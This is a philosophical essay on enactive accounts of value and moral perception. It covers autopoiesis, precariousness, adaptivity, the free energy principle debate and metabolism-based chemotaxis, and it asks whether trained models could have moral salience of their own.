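# Enactive sense-making and moral perception: whether seeing what matters depends on being a living, vulnerable system

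## The claim that living systems bring value into the world

Enactivism is the view, in philosophy of mind and cognitive science, that cognition is something living systems do. Enactivists think an organism brings about a meaningful world by acting in its surroundings, whereas in more orthodox theories it builds a representation of a world that was already there. Enactivists who start from biology also claim that nothing was good or bad for anything until there were systems that produce themselves, can fall apart, and regulate their activity to avoid falling apart. On this view, sugar was a molecule with a certain structure before there were organisms, and it became food when something could live on it.

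Several enactive authors extend this claim about value from bacteria to human perception, and then to ethics, where people often see that something is wrong before they have reasoned about it. If this kind of seeing arises from a living thing's concern for itself, a system with nothing to lose may be incapable of it, however fluently it talks about right and wrong.

### From *The Embodied Mind* to *Mind in Life*

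The neurobiologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced the word "enaction" in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Enactivism*, the book's themes were biological autonomy as the key to minds, the need to take lived experience seriously, and the use of Buddhist thought and practice to reform cognitive science. In the early 1970s, Varela had worked with Humberto Maturana in Santiago on autopoiesis, the self-production of living cells. That theory had no place for purposes. Villalobos and Ward, in *Living Systems*, describe it as strictly naturalistic, meaning that living things, like everything else in nature, act without goals, and they think later enactivists were not entitled to reintroduce goals. The return to goals began in earnest with *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002),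 which argued that organisms really do have purposes and values. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added adaptivity, an organism's capacity to tell whether it is drifting toward or away from breakdown and to act accordingly. Thompson's book *Mind in Life* (2007) then joined this biology to phenomenology, the philosophical description of experience as people live it. Other branches of enactivism, chiefly the sensorimotor and radical ones, drop or dispute parts of this account.

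Weber and Varela took their problem from Kant, who held that human beings must judge organisms as if they were purposes but can never know whether they are. They answer that a cell keeps making the components it consists of and would cease to exist if it stopped. Its existence therefore depends on the outcome of its own activity, and they call maintaining that outcome the organism's basic purpose. Things outside the cell then matter to it only through how they affect the continuation of this process. This gives them a valence, a good or bad character for that cell, which in its simplest form is attraction or rejection. Sucrose, for example, has no significance as food until a bacterium swims toward more of it and uses it to keep itself going. Weber and Varela conclude that "a world without organisms would be a world without meaning."

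Weber and Varela support this claim partly with cell biology and partly by drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who made metabolism central to his account of life. Jonas thought that we recognise purpose in other creatures because we know from our own case what it is to want to go on living. A reader could accept everything Weber and Varela write about membranes and metabolism and still doubt this appeal to our own experience.

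Thompson worried early on that "organisms bring value into the world" could be heard as "organisms make up their world". In *Living Ways of Sense Making*, Thompson (2011) recalls that while he and Varela were drafting *The Embodied Mind*, he kept changing the subject of sentences about enacting a world from the organism to the coupling between organism and environment. Whether more sucrose is better than less depends on the bacterium, but sucrose must also be able to form a gradient and cross a cell membrane, and the bacterium does not give it those properties.

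### Noticing that something is wrong

Six colleagues are having lunch. Somebody makes a joke about people who leave the office at five, and the table laughs. A woman who leaves at five to collect her son stops talking and begins to tidy her tray. Ana, sitting across from her, notices at once. The joke stops being funny to Ana before she has formed any opinion about it. Ben also sees the woman and hears the joke, but he carries on with his story.

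Ben may have the right principles. If asked, he would agree that one shouldn't humiliate a colleague, and that evening he might even recall that she had gone quiet. But at the table, her silence stood out to Ana, and not to Ben, as something that called for a response. Standing out in this way is called moral salience. A perceiver can miss what matters or see a need that isn't there, as Ana would have if the woman had merely remembered a phone call. A person can also notice a need without acting on it. Van Grunsven (2021), in *Enactivism and the Paradox of Moral Perception*, describes a subway car in which four men sing for change while most passengers look down at their shoes, though they have plainly seen the singers.

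Iris Murdoch, John McDowell and Lawrence Blum locate a large part of ethical skill in perception, before choice and deliberation. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Murdoch imagines a woman who finds her son's wife common and noisy but treats her impeccably. By looking again, patiently and more justly, the woman comes to find her fresh and spontaneous. Her conduct never changes, so any moral progress she makes is in how she sees. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), McDowell describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require, and doubts that anyone could write that sensitivity out as a set of rules. Ben's case best fits Blum's point in "Moral Perception and Particularity" (1991) that a principle is of no use to someone who does not see that it applies to his situation.

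None of these philosophers bases the capacity on biological self-maintenance. Murdoch writes about attention and the selfish fantasy that gets in its way, and McDowell about upbringing. Van Grunsven brings Murdoch and enactivism together. She uses "moral perception" to mean the ordinary experience of other people as minded, feeling subjects with their own point of view, and sets aside the idea of a special moral sense, which she associates with G. E. Moore. A commuter who leans against the subway door but not against the passenger next to him already treats that passenger's sense of bodily space as something that matters. Van Grunsven thinks seeing people this way is ethically laden from the start. She takes from Murdoch, who called the attempt to see another person clearly an endless task, the point that it is also hard.

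### Valence, norms, reasons and claims

The word "value" has several meanings in this literature, and the argument about moral salience changes depending on which kind of value an author has shown.

A thing's *valence* is how good or bad it is for a particular system. Sucrose has positive valence for the bacterium that feeds on it. The fact that sucrose is good for the bacterium leaves open whether anyone else should care.

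A *norm* is a standard that a system can meet or fail to meet. Suppose a bacterium swims into a poison that excites the same receptors as sugar. The poison will harm the bacterium, but that doesn't settle whether the bacterium has made a mistake by a standard of its own, rather than one applied by an observer.

A *reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, and that an agent could in principle take into account, weigh against others, or ignore. Ben has a reason to change the subject at lunch even though he feels nothing amiss, so someone can have a reason without the matching valence. The bacterium has valence but, on most accounts of reasons, probably has no reasons.

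A *moral claim* is what another person is entitled to ask of you. Ana's discomfort, by contrast, is a valence for Ana. She could get rid of it by taking her tray to another table, but the woman would still be owed whatever she was owed before, perhaps a kind word or somebody telling the joker to stop.

Enactive texts sometimes move from one of these to another within a sentence. Di Paolo and Thompson, in *The Enactive Approach*, write that a system which registers its conditions as better or worse thereby establishes a perspective from which its interactions acquire a "normative status". This is a step from valence to a norm. Weber and Varela go further, holding that we cannot deny our own purposiveness without denying our status as sentient beings with "a right to the pursuit of an undisturbed life". Other people have to respect a right, but up to that point the paper has been about how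 organisms relate to themselves. Each step may be defensible, but each needs its own defence, and an account that succeeds for valence could fail for claims.

### The argument about trained models

Put together, the enactive account of value and the view that ethical skill lies largely in noticing suggest an argument about artificial systems:

1. Valence exists only for precarious, self-individuating, adaptive systems.
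2. Moral salience in ethical skill depends on such valence.
3. Trained models are not such systems.

Therefore trained models have no moral salience of their own.

A system is precarious if its processes would run down without the network they sustain. It is self-individuating if it produces and maintains the distinction between itself and its surroundings, as a cell does but a river does not. A trained model is a system, such as a language model, whose behaviour comes from optimising a loss or reward that people chose.

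The words "of their own" limit the conclusion quite a lot. A language model given a transcript of the lunch might well flag the woman's silence, and the joker might apologise as a result. That is consistent with the argument, since a smoke alarm also detects something that matters to the tenants. But according to the argument, nothing stands out to the model as calling for a response, and good performance on transcripts doesn't by itself settle whether that is true.

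The premise about moral salience has to be made more exact before the conclusion follows. In the lunch scene, things can go badly for both the woman and Ana. The joke was bad for the woman, and seeing her reaction was unpleasant for Ana. If moral salience only required someone whose life can go well or badly, the woman would meet that requirement, and a model reading the transcript would be no worse placed than Ana. The argument therefore requires that the perceiver, Ana, have something at stake herself. "Depends" is also ambiguous. People may need feelings and needs of their own to learn what to notice, in which case some other system could learn it another way. Or having something at stake may be part of what such noticing is. The argument excludes trained models only if nothing can substitute for having something at stake.

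Enactive authors assert the premise about valence directly. Weber and Varela do so, and *Making Sense of Sense-Making* (Thompson and Stapleton, 2009) describes autonomous agents as generating and sustaining themselves and thereby bringing forth their own domains of meaning and value. The list of conditions has grown over time. Weber and Varela derived value from self-production. By 2011 Thompson held that adaptivity was also necessary, and Di Paolo and Thompson built precariousness into the definition of autonomy. The later definition does not require any particular chemistry. It gives a procedure for testing whether a system's processes depend on one another in the right way, and Di Paolo and Thompson allow that a body need not consist exclusively of biochemical or physiological processes. Weber and Varela write of "organisms", but the newer wording could in principle cover systems that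 nobody would call organisms.

The premise that moral salience depends on valence is mostly a reconstruction, though enactive writers provide material for it. Varela wrote about ethical know-how, the skill of responding well without first deriving the response from rules. Thompson divides sense-making into openness to the environment, the positive or negative valence of what the organism encounters, and the direction it takes in response, and he treats human empathy as a later form of sense-making. Enactive ethics has since become a small field, with an issue of the journal *Topoi*. Dierckxsens's *Introduction* (2022) to that issue begins by tracing a path from bodily interactions to complex relations between people. Van Grunsven comes closest to the premise, but she writes only that needs, skills, habits and styles of interaction *shape* our perception of others, which is weaker than saying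 that a being without needs could not perceive them. When she considers extending her account to animals, she appeals to the idea that all living things have a perspective of concern on a world that matters to them. That idea places concern in the creature being perceived, whereas the argument about trained models requires it in the perceiver.

Enactive authors have long said something similar to the premise about trained models, but about machines in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard contrast between living systems, which generate their own norms, and "heteronomous machines", which run on instructions from outside. A language model fits that description awkwardly, since nobody wrote its behaviour down as instructions, although people did choose what training would reward. Di Paolo and Thompson argue that a model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous,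 just as a fluid-dynamics model of a river is not a river. They doubt that conventional computation can capture precariousness, but they leave open whether some other modelling technique could capture everything that autonomy involves. Their examples are simulations of bacteria. A language model doesn't simulate an organism, so applying the river comparison to it requires a further argument about what such a model consists of and what keeps it running.

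## Self-producing systems and what makes them precarious

### A tree, a watch and a car engine

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant uses a tree to explain what he calls a natural purpose. The tree grows its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, so repeatedly stripping them off would kill it. For Kant, something is a natural purpose if it is both cause and effect of itself. Its parts depend on the whole for their existence and form, and they produce one another. In a watch, by contrast, one wheel moves the next but doesn't produce it, and the watch can't grow a replacement for a missing part. Its parts fit together because a watchmaker made them according to a plan.

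Mutual production alone doesn't obviously answer Kant's doubt about whether organisms really are purposes. It gives no reason to think that losing its leaves matters to the tree. Weber and Varela found such a reason in Jonas's account of metabolism in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966).

A stone lasts because its matter stays where it is, whereas an organism keeps its form while its matter changes. Fuel passes through a car engine as well, but the engine doesn't consist of last week's petrol, and it will still be an engine after a winter in the garage. An animal's body consists almost entirely of what it took in earlier, and if it stops taking things in, the body goes too. Jonas concluded that an organism's existence is its own doing and that it can fail at it. It can do without any particular batch of matter, but it always needs some. (He also credited simple organisms with a kind of concern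 for their own being, which critics consider anthropomorphic.)

### Autopoiesis and operational closure

*Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) restates Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. These components must, through their interactions, keep regenerating the network that produces them, which is self-production. They must also make the system a concrete unit by determining where in space the network extends, which is self-distinction.

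A cell meets both conditions. Its membrane holds catalysts close together, and without it they would drift apart and many of the cell's reactions would slow down or stop. Those reactions make the material that repairs the membrane. A crystal growing in a saturated solution organises itself, has a sharp edge and may last for centuries, but it doesn't qualify because nothing in it remakes the processes that formed it.

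The definition concerns a system's organisation, the relations that make it the kind of system it is. The system's structure, its molecules and their arrangement, can change constantly. A cell may replace most of its proteins and remain autopoietic throughout.

In 1979 Varela extended the idea to nervous and immune systems, where "production" in the chemical sense fits less well. The more general property is operational closure, and Di Paolo and Thompson explain how to identify it. A scientist interferes with one process at a time and records what happens to the others. Turning down a thermostat changes the temperature of her lab, but unplugging the air conditioning stops temperature regulation altogether. The air conditioning is therefore an enabling condition for the regulation. For each enabling condition, she draws an arrow from the process she stopped to the process that stopped as a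 result. A set of processes is operationally closed if every process in it has at least one arrow from another member and at least one to another member. *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* describes closure in almost Kantian terms, with each process both a means of producing the others and a product of their activity.

An operationally closed system can still depend on things outside it. A plant needs sunlight, but the sun doesn't need the plant, so the sun is outside the loop formed by the plant's own processes. A scientist has some freedom in what she studies and could miss a cell's loop by never looking at the membrane, but the loop is there whether or not she finds it. Enactivists can therefore claim that a cell marks itself off from its surroundings, while astronomers draw a galaxy's limits where it is convenient.

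### The inference to value

Di Paolo's 2005 paper on adaptivity sets out Weber and Varela's argument. By producing itself, a system defines itself as a distinct unit and also defines a norm, which is to keep going. It evaluates whatever it encounters by that norm, and this creates a perspective from which things are good or bad.

The claim that self-production defines a unit is fairly secure, since the definition of autopoiesis includes self-distinction. Calling the continuation of the process a "norm" is more contentious. A toxin can also have bad consequences for a bacterium without the bacterium evaluating it, and Di Paolo himself holds that self-production without adaptivity isn't enough for evaluation.

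The inference also relies on Jonas's point that an organism can fail. If a system would continue to exist no matter what happened to it, nothing it met could help or hinder its existence. The definitions of autopoiesis and operational closure don't include this requirement, and later enactivists added it and called it precariousness.

### Precariousness, and a glider

Di Paolo and Thompson point out that closure alone is easy to find. In a cellular automaton (a grid of squares that change state by fixed rules), a pattern may reach an equilibrium in which each square keeps its state because its neighbours keep theirs. The dependencies form a closed loop, but few people would call the pattern autonomous.

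Di Paolo and Thompson call a process in a closed network precarious if it would stop or run down without the enabling relations that the network provides. This means more than being impermanent, since every material process stops eventually. Suppose a technician has added so much of an enzyme to a culture dish that one of a cell's reactions would continue in the dish after the cell burst. The cell enables that reaction, but the reaction isn't precarious, because the added enzyme would keep it going without the cell.

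In an autonomous system, each process tends to stop, and the others keep it going. This is why Di Paolo and Thompson doubt that conventional computation can capture precariousness. A programmer can write a function that makes some variable decay, but the function itself keeps working however badly the simulated cell is doing. In a real cell, the parts that carry out the processes can themselves break down.

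Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrate them with a glider in the Game of Life, John Conway's cellular automaton. Every square in the game's grid is live or dead. At each step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. All other squares are dead at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five live squares that reappears after four steps, shifted one square diagonally. It travels because squares become live ahead of it and die behind it, so a glider, like Jonas's organism, keeps its form while what it consists of changes. Gliders don't have to be placed on the grid deliberately, and often arise from small random patterns, as *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) notes.

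Beer has analysed gliders in these terms since *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). In this setting, a process is one square being switched on, switched off or maintained by the squares around it. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, map the glider's processes in all its orientations and surroundings, finding 352 with 5,912 dependencies. Thirty-two processes depend on the others but enable none, so they fall outside the closed loop. They involve squares that the glider sheds as it moves, a sort of waste.

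*Systemic fragility* concerns the individual as a whole. Beer and colleagues explain that an individual can be fragile in this way only if it emerges from an underlying medium into which it can decay. For example, when a glider runs into other live squares and breaks up, the grid and its rules remain.

*Processual fragility* concerns the processes that make up the individual, and corresponds to the condition that Di Paolo and Thompson defined. A square ahead of the glider becomes live only because three of its neighbours are live, and those neighbours are live because of earlier processes in the glider. Without the rest of the glider, the square would not become live. However, the rule that three live neighbours make a square live never degrades.

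*Thermodynamic fragility* concerns energy. A cell without food runs down even if nothing attacks it. In the ordinary Game of Life, the grid updates without using energy. To make a glider fragile in this way, one would have to change the game, for instance by giving each square a limited supply of fuel for switching on or off.

Beer and Di Paolo characterise each fragility by which aspects of a system are fixed by definition and which emerge, and so fall apart without continual upkeep. The same distinction applies to models of cells. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, found that when such models include death at all, the modeller usually decides what counts as dying. In one model of *E. coli*, the cell dies when a hole in its wall exceeds a critical size. The glider needs no such chosen threshold, because the rules of the grid determine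 which surroundings will destroy it.

Most possible surroundings destroy a glider in Conway's Game of Life. Beer and colleagues counted the possible arrangements of a glider and its nearby squares, 78 squares in total. About 144 quadrillion arrangements have a glider at the centre, and it survives the next step in about 183 trillion of them, or one in 790. This count doesn't measure how long a glider is likely to last, because it gives crowded surroundings the same weight as empty ones, and a glider on an otherwise empty grid lasts for ever.

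Enactivism needs processual fragility, which is part of its definition of autonomy, and systemic fragility, since without it there would be no individual that could cease to exist. Whether it also needs thermodynamic fragility is less clear. Energy isn't part of the formal definition of autonomy, and a glider has a closed, self-renewing organisation without it. But Jonas's argument is about a body that must keep taking in matter and energy, and a glider on an empty grid needs nothing. If Jonas is right that an organism's stake in its surroundings comes from this need, a system must have all three kinds of fragility before anything can be good or bad for it.

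### A pebble, a candle flame and a hurricane

A pebble persists without anything having to happen inside it. It will eventually wear away, but it isn't precarious in the relevant sense, because none of its parts keeps another from collapsing. Yet it lasts far longer than any bacterium. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) uses this kind of comparison to argue against the popular idea that life is essentially about stability. If that idea were right, inert matter would already have what organisms seek and never achieve.

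A candle flame is a more awkward case because it seems to meet the letter of the definition of autonomy. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* summarises Bickhard's account of the flame as a self-maintaining process. The flame's heat vaporises wax, which burns and gives off more heat. The heat also creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste. If the scientist with her arrows studied the flame, she would find a closed loop of enabling conditions, and cooling it far enough would stop the whole loop.

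A hurricane also helps to sustain itself. Warm seawater evaporates, and the vapour releases heat as it condenses, which makes the air rise. Surface pressure then falls, drawing in wind that drives more evaporation. When the storm moves over land, it loses its supply of vapour and dissipates. *Enactivism and the Origins of Life* (2016), a talk abstract, cites hurricanes and sand dunes as non-living things that are precarious and form distinct individuals. It concludes that enactivists should treat life as an extreme example of something found elsewhere in nature.

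An enactivist who accepts this conclusion must allow either that flames have a trace of valence or that valence requires something more. Self-production in the stricter sense would rule out the flame, which makes neither its wick nor its wax, and adaptivity might rule it out too. But if either is required, the argument about value no longer depends on precarious closure alone.

In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) thinks the definition of autonomy is at fault. One of her examples is the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which matches supply to demand to keep the transmission lines at 400 kilovolts. The centre itself runs on electricity, so if it did its job badly enough for long enough, its backup generators would run out and it would shut down. In a weak sense, then, its operation depends on its own success. The water cycle also consists of processes that keep one another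 going. But the control centre's transistors and copper wires don't fall apart in a blackout, and when the power returns it can carry on as before. By contrast, a cell's enzymes and membrane depend for their repair and replacement on the metabolism they make possible.

Nave therefore replaces closure of processes with closure of constraints, an idea she takes from the theoretical biologists Montévil, Moreno and Mossio. A constraint is a structure, such as a membrane or an enzyme, that channels a flow of energy or matter without being used up by it. A system has closure of constraints when the flows its constraints channel also rebuild those constraints. The control centre lacks this closure, and so does the candle, which burns its wick instead of rebuilding it. The hurricane is a less clear case because it has no fixed parts, but the shape of its moving air guides the flow that sustains it.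 It could count as a network of constraints or as one large pattern keeping itself going, depending on how finely one divides up the storm.

Nave's contrast between a machine that can be switched back on and a cell that disintegrates for good also needs some qualification. McShaffrey and colleagues note that dormant organisms with almost no metabolism can revive. A dormant spore is rather like the control centre during a blackout, but unlike the control centre, it can rebuild its own parts once it revives.

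### The dispute with the free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a much more general account of how things persist, the free energy principle. He introduced it as a theory of the brain and later extended it to all living systems. The surprise of a state *x* is −ln *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of finding the system in that state over the long run. A fish is usually in water, so a fish lying on a deck is in a surprising state. Free energy is never lower than surprise, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

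The argument begins with a system that has settled into a non-equilibrium steady state. Energy and matter flow through it and its variables keep fluctuating, but the probabilities *p*(*x*) no longer change. In a simple case, one can then write the system's average motion as

*f*(*x*) = (Γ + *Q*) ∇ ln *p*(*x*).

Γ represents the strength of the random fluctuations, and its term pushes the system toward more probable, less surprising states. *Q* describes circulation among equally probable states. Friston also assumes a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of the system from the outside. Once one knows the blanket's state, the outside gives no further information about the inside. He derives from these assumptions that the system will appear to maintain its own integrity, and he takes this to cover autopoiesis.

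Di Paolo and colleagues deny that it does. A system may keep its integrity and persist without producing itself, as the crystal does. Friston's derivation assumes that the blanket is present, and no process in the system has to make or repair it. They point out that Friston himself recognised that something more is needed to distinguish an organism from a petrified stone.

They also object to treating a Markov blanket as a statistical version of operational closure. Closure concerns which processes would stop without which others, while a Markov blanket concerns which variables carry information about which others. A system can have one without the other. For example, a cell can remain operationally closed while gravity and ionising radiation, which it doesn't regulate, act on its interior. A cell membrane is also one of the processes in the loop, so it doesn't stand between the loop and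 the world as a blanket is supposed to.

Their deepest objection is that *p* and the law of motion that follows from it are fixed in a steady state, while living things change which states are open to them and which rules their behaviour follows. When an infant goes from crawling to walking, for example, a model of the muscle sequences used in crawling doesn't by itself generate those used in walking. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that sense-making consists largely of such transitions, so a theory that assumes the transitions are over leaves it out. They direct this objection at the principle as it stood in 2022, and say they have no proof that a later version couldn't meet it.

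Defenders of the free energy principle had already responded to some of these objections, and Di Paolo and colleagues quote several of the responses. Ramstead and co-authors (2021) call the link between Markov blankets and operational closure "fairly straightforward", and hold that the principle implements enactivism and in a sense absorbs its older form. Bruineberg and co-authors (2018) want to drop the picture of a brain making inferences behind a barrier and apply the principle to the whole organism in its surroundings. Some free energy models also track sequences nested within longer sequences, and so partly capture change over time. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that these models still rely on relations that stay roughly constant.

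Kirchhoff (2018) accepts that the free energy principle applies to systems without minds, but thinks systems with minds differ in degree. On his account, mentality arises when organisms minimise free energy through active inference, which means acting to bring about the sensations they expect. Nave doesn't think a difference of degree answers the worry that the principle covers too much. Even a pendulum returns to its most probable state after a push, so on her view the free energy theorist must either treat talk of goals as a convenient way of speaking or accept what she calls "mathematically-motivated animism".

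Kirchhoff concedes that the free energy principle does not explain how a meaningful perspective arises. In 2017, he and Froese had proposed that the enactive conditions of autonomy, adaptivity and sense-making should restrict where the principle applies. The two theories could then work together, but the enactive theory would supply the distinction between a bacterium and a pendulum.

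## How conditions become better or worse for a system

### Falling off a cliff

In his 2005 paper on adaptivity, Di Paolo used the example of a fall to show how little self-production offers as a norm. A network of processes either goes on producing itself or it doesn't, so any state in which it does is as good as any other. The cells of an animal that has walked off a cliff keep making proteins and repairing their membranes until it lands, so the animal is still producing itself and, by that standard, nothing is going wrong during the fall.

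Maturana and Varela accepted this consequence, holding that an organism is adapted for as long as it lives and that no living organism is more adapted than another. This was consistent with their theory, which had no place for purposes. It is a problem for Weber and Varela, who wanted to explain why a bacterium is attracted to some things and rejects others. An organism can be hungry or ill for weeks without dying, and by an all-or-nothing norm it is doing as well as a healthy one.

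Self-producing systems are also robust, meaning they survive some disturbance. But a merely robust system may nearly break down, recover by luck, and respond to the next disturbance of the same kind exactly as before. Di Paolo introduced the concept of adaptivity to address this limitation.

### What the definition of adaptivity requires

Di Paolo's definition builds on *Design for a Brain* (1952), in which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described an animal in terms of essential variables, such as its temperature, which must stay within limits if the animal is to live. The animal's viability set is all the combinations of values it can survive. For Ashby, behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the essential variables inside this set. Di Paolo added that it also matters whether they are moving toward the set's boundary or away from it.

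In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) call his definition perhaps the most complete available. It is dense, and each clause has a purpose.

Adaptivity is a system's capacity to regulate "its states and its relation to the environment". An animal that is getting cold can shiver, which changes its own state, or move into the sun, which changes its relation to its surroundings. A system needs this capacity only "in some circumstances", so a mouse that can escape cats but not owls still has it.

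An adaptive system has to regulate itself when its states are "sufficiently close to the boundary of viability". Further inside the viability set, it can do nothing and still be adaptive.

Near the boundary, the system must distinguish tendencies that will move it toward the boundary from those that will move it away, and act on the difference. As a result, the harmful tendencies either turn into beneficial ones or become more like them. Slowing a decline therefore meets this requirement, even if the system can't reverse it.

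The system thereby avoids reaching the boundary "with an outward velocity". A car meets this last condition if it brakes to a halt exactly at the edge of a cliff, but not if it reaches the edge at thirty miles an hour.

### An invented cell with two places to feed

In this invented example, a cell has a reserve of energy and dies when the reserve reaches 0. It burns 2 units a minute. A poor patch of food supplies 1 unit a minute, so the reserve of a cell that stays there falls by 1 unit a minute. A rich patch supplies 3, so the reserve grows by 1.

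Suppose the cell is in the poor patch with a reserve of 10. It is alive and everything inside it works, but it will be dead in 10 minutes if it stays there. In the rich patch it won't starve. If we judge the patches only by whether the cell can exist in its present state, we miss this difference, because it can exist in both.

A merely robust cell stays where it is. Its reserve keeps it alive for a while, and a bigger reserve would keep it alive longer, but nothing it does depends on whether the reserve is rising or falling. An adaptive cell might swim off whenever its reserve is below 20 and falling, then settle again where the reserve starts to rise. With a reserve of 10 in the poor patch, this cell would leave.

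The adaptive cell has to both monitor its condition and regulate what it does. Suppose a cell turned blue whenever its reserve was below 20 and falling, but never moved. A biologist could predict its death from its colour, but the cell would stay where it was whether the patch was rich or poor. Now suppose another cell swam off every five minutes whatever its condition. It would leave rich patches as readily as poor ones. It would change its relation to the environment without distinguishing the changes that help it from those that harm it. Only a cell whose monitoring controls its swimming treats the poor patch as something to get away from.

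Value in this example comes in degrees because some patches bring the cell to its limit faster than others, and because the time the cell has left also depends on its reserve.

| Where the cell is | Supply per minute | Net change per minute | Time to death from a reserve of 10 | Time to death from a reserve of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0 | −2 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Poor patch | 1 | −1 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
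| Middling patch | 1.5 | −0.5 | 20 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Rich patch | 3 | +1 | It does not starve | It does not starve |

A cell with a reserve of 10 is better off moving from the poor patch to the middling one, even though the middling patch will eventually kill it too. Di Paolo's wording about making harmful tendencies more like beneficial ones allows for this case.

The example also has a neutral zone. With a reserve of 40, the adaptive cell does nothing about being in the poor patch, and for the next 20 minutes it behaves just as it would in the rich one. An observer could calculate that the patch is already bad for the cell, but the cell doesn't yet distinguish it from a good one. The surroundings' effect on the cell's prospects and the cell's response to them both vary by degree, but one can change without the other. The cell's sensitivity could also be a poor match for its situation.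 If it reacted only when its reserve fell below 2, and the rich patch were three minutes' swim away, it would need 6 units for the journey and die after one minute.

The example simply stipulates that the cell dies at 0 and reacts at 20. Barandiaran and Egbert object that Di Paolo's definition leaves similar questions open, because it doesn't specify how close to the boundary is "sufficiently close" or how to measure a tendency. In *Adaptivity*, Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) argue that adaptivity also requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the processes that build the organism. If the mechanism that switches the cell from feeding to swimming simply varied with the rest of its metabolism, it could hardly correct the metabolism when something went wrong. But the subsystem can't be wholly separate either. Barandiaran and Moreno deny that a robot steered by remote control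 is truly adaptive, however well it avoids damage, because the adaptivity lies in the person steering.

### A bacterium that swims toward sugar it cannot use

Varela's standard example of sense-making was a bacterium swimming up a gradient of sugar. *E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella, long filaments that work like propellers. The cell runs in a fairly straight line when they turn counter-clockwise, and tumbles into a random new direction when they turn clockwise. It compares the current concentration of sugar with the concentration a moment ago, and tends to keep running if the level has risen and to tumble if it hasn't. One cell's path looks erratic, but a population drifts toward the sugar. This movement toward or away from chemicals is called chemotaxis.

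The bacterium illustrates adaptivity only if its swimming depends on what sugar does for it. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler published evidence that it doesn't. *E. coli* swam toward some chemicals that it couldn't metabolise and didn't swim toward others that it metabolised extensively. Attractants still attracted cells that already had something else to live on. Some mutants no longer swam toward a chemical but could still metabolise it. Attractants with similar structures also interfered with one another, as they would if they were competing for the same receptor. Adler concluded that metabolising an attractant was neither necessary nor sufficient for chemotaxis.

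If that explanation is complete, the cell responds to the fit between a molecule and a receptor on its surface, and any benefit from the sugar comes afterwards. The receptors are there because ancestors that had them fed better. But only the biologist describing the present cell, not the cell itself, would be distinguishing conditions that sustain it from conditions that don't.

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, collected later findings that complicate Adler's conclusion. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* ignores substances that resemble its attractants but that it can't metabolise. When experimenters block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops swimming toward that attractant but still swims toward others. Even in *E. coli*, Zhulin and colleagues observed attraction to glycerol at levels similar to those at which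 Adler had found none. *E. coli* also swims toward oxygen only if it can use it.

In these cases, metabolism influences the signalling pathway that runs from the receptors to the flagella. Egbert and colleagues tested how much a cell could do without receptors or a signalling pathway, if its metabolism controlled its swimming directly. They put 100 simulated cells, evenly spaced, in a square 200 units across. Each cell contained a catalyst that used a source of energy and a raw material to make more of itself. The catalyst also broke down steadily, so it dwindled without enough of both resources. The cells swam forward by default, and metabolism affected movement only through each cell's chance of tumbling at each step, which was proportional to the amount of catalyst inside it.

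A well-fed cell in this model tumbles so often that it hardly goes anywhere. A starving cell mostly runs, wandering at random until it reaches a place where it can feed. Egbert and colleagues call this selective stopping. They placed the cells in six kinds of surroundings.

When both resources were concentrated in one place, the simulated cells gathered there. The next experiment added a second pair of usable resources, spread evenly through the whole square. The gathering largely disappeared, because the cells could feed well enough wherever they were, even though richer food was available. This resembles the neutral zone of the invented cell.

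The third experiment had two different foods in separate corners, and the cells collected in both. Halfway through, the researchers added a chemical that blocked the metabolism of one food. The cells left that corner and stayed in the other, much as *A. brasilense* does. In the fourth, the cells had food everywhere, and the researchers introduced a metabolic poison that was strongest at one point. The cells moved away from it, although they could detect it only through its effect on their catalyst.

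In the fifth experiment, a cell's response to a resource depended on where the cell had been. The resource, on the right side of the square, was useless without another compound, which was available only in a strip on the left. Cells that wandered through the strip took in some of the compound, and from then on the resource on the right attracted them. It didn't attract cells that had never been to the strip. In the sixth experiment, two necessary resources increased in perpendicular directions, and there was also a poison. Across 50 runs, with 5,000 cells in total, the cells collected where the combination of all three allowed their metabolism to keep going, rather than where either resource was most plentiful.

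These results give enactivists an existence proof that a chemical can attract or repel a cell because of its effect on the cell's self-production, and that the same chemical can change from neutral to attractive as the cell changes. Egbert and colleagues infer that biologists shouldn't permanently classify compounds as attractants or repellents, because a compound's significance for behaviour depends on the metabolism it enters. They add that such a cell can respond suitably to a poison that neither it nor its ancestors have encountered.

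But the simulation can't show that *E. coli* works this way. Egbert and colleagues chose its reaction rates by hand to produce the phenomena that interested them, the simulated cells use no energy to swim, and they describe the model as a proof of concept. One real mechanism might resemble the simulated one. Fumarate, a product of ordinary metabolism, acts directly on the switch of the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely. *E. coli* can also perform some chemotaxis after losing most of its usual signalling pathway, but when the model was published, nobody had tested whether fumarate was responsible.

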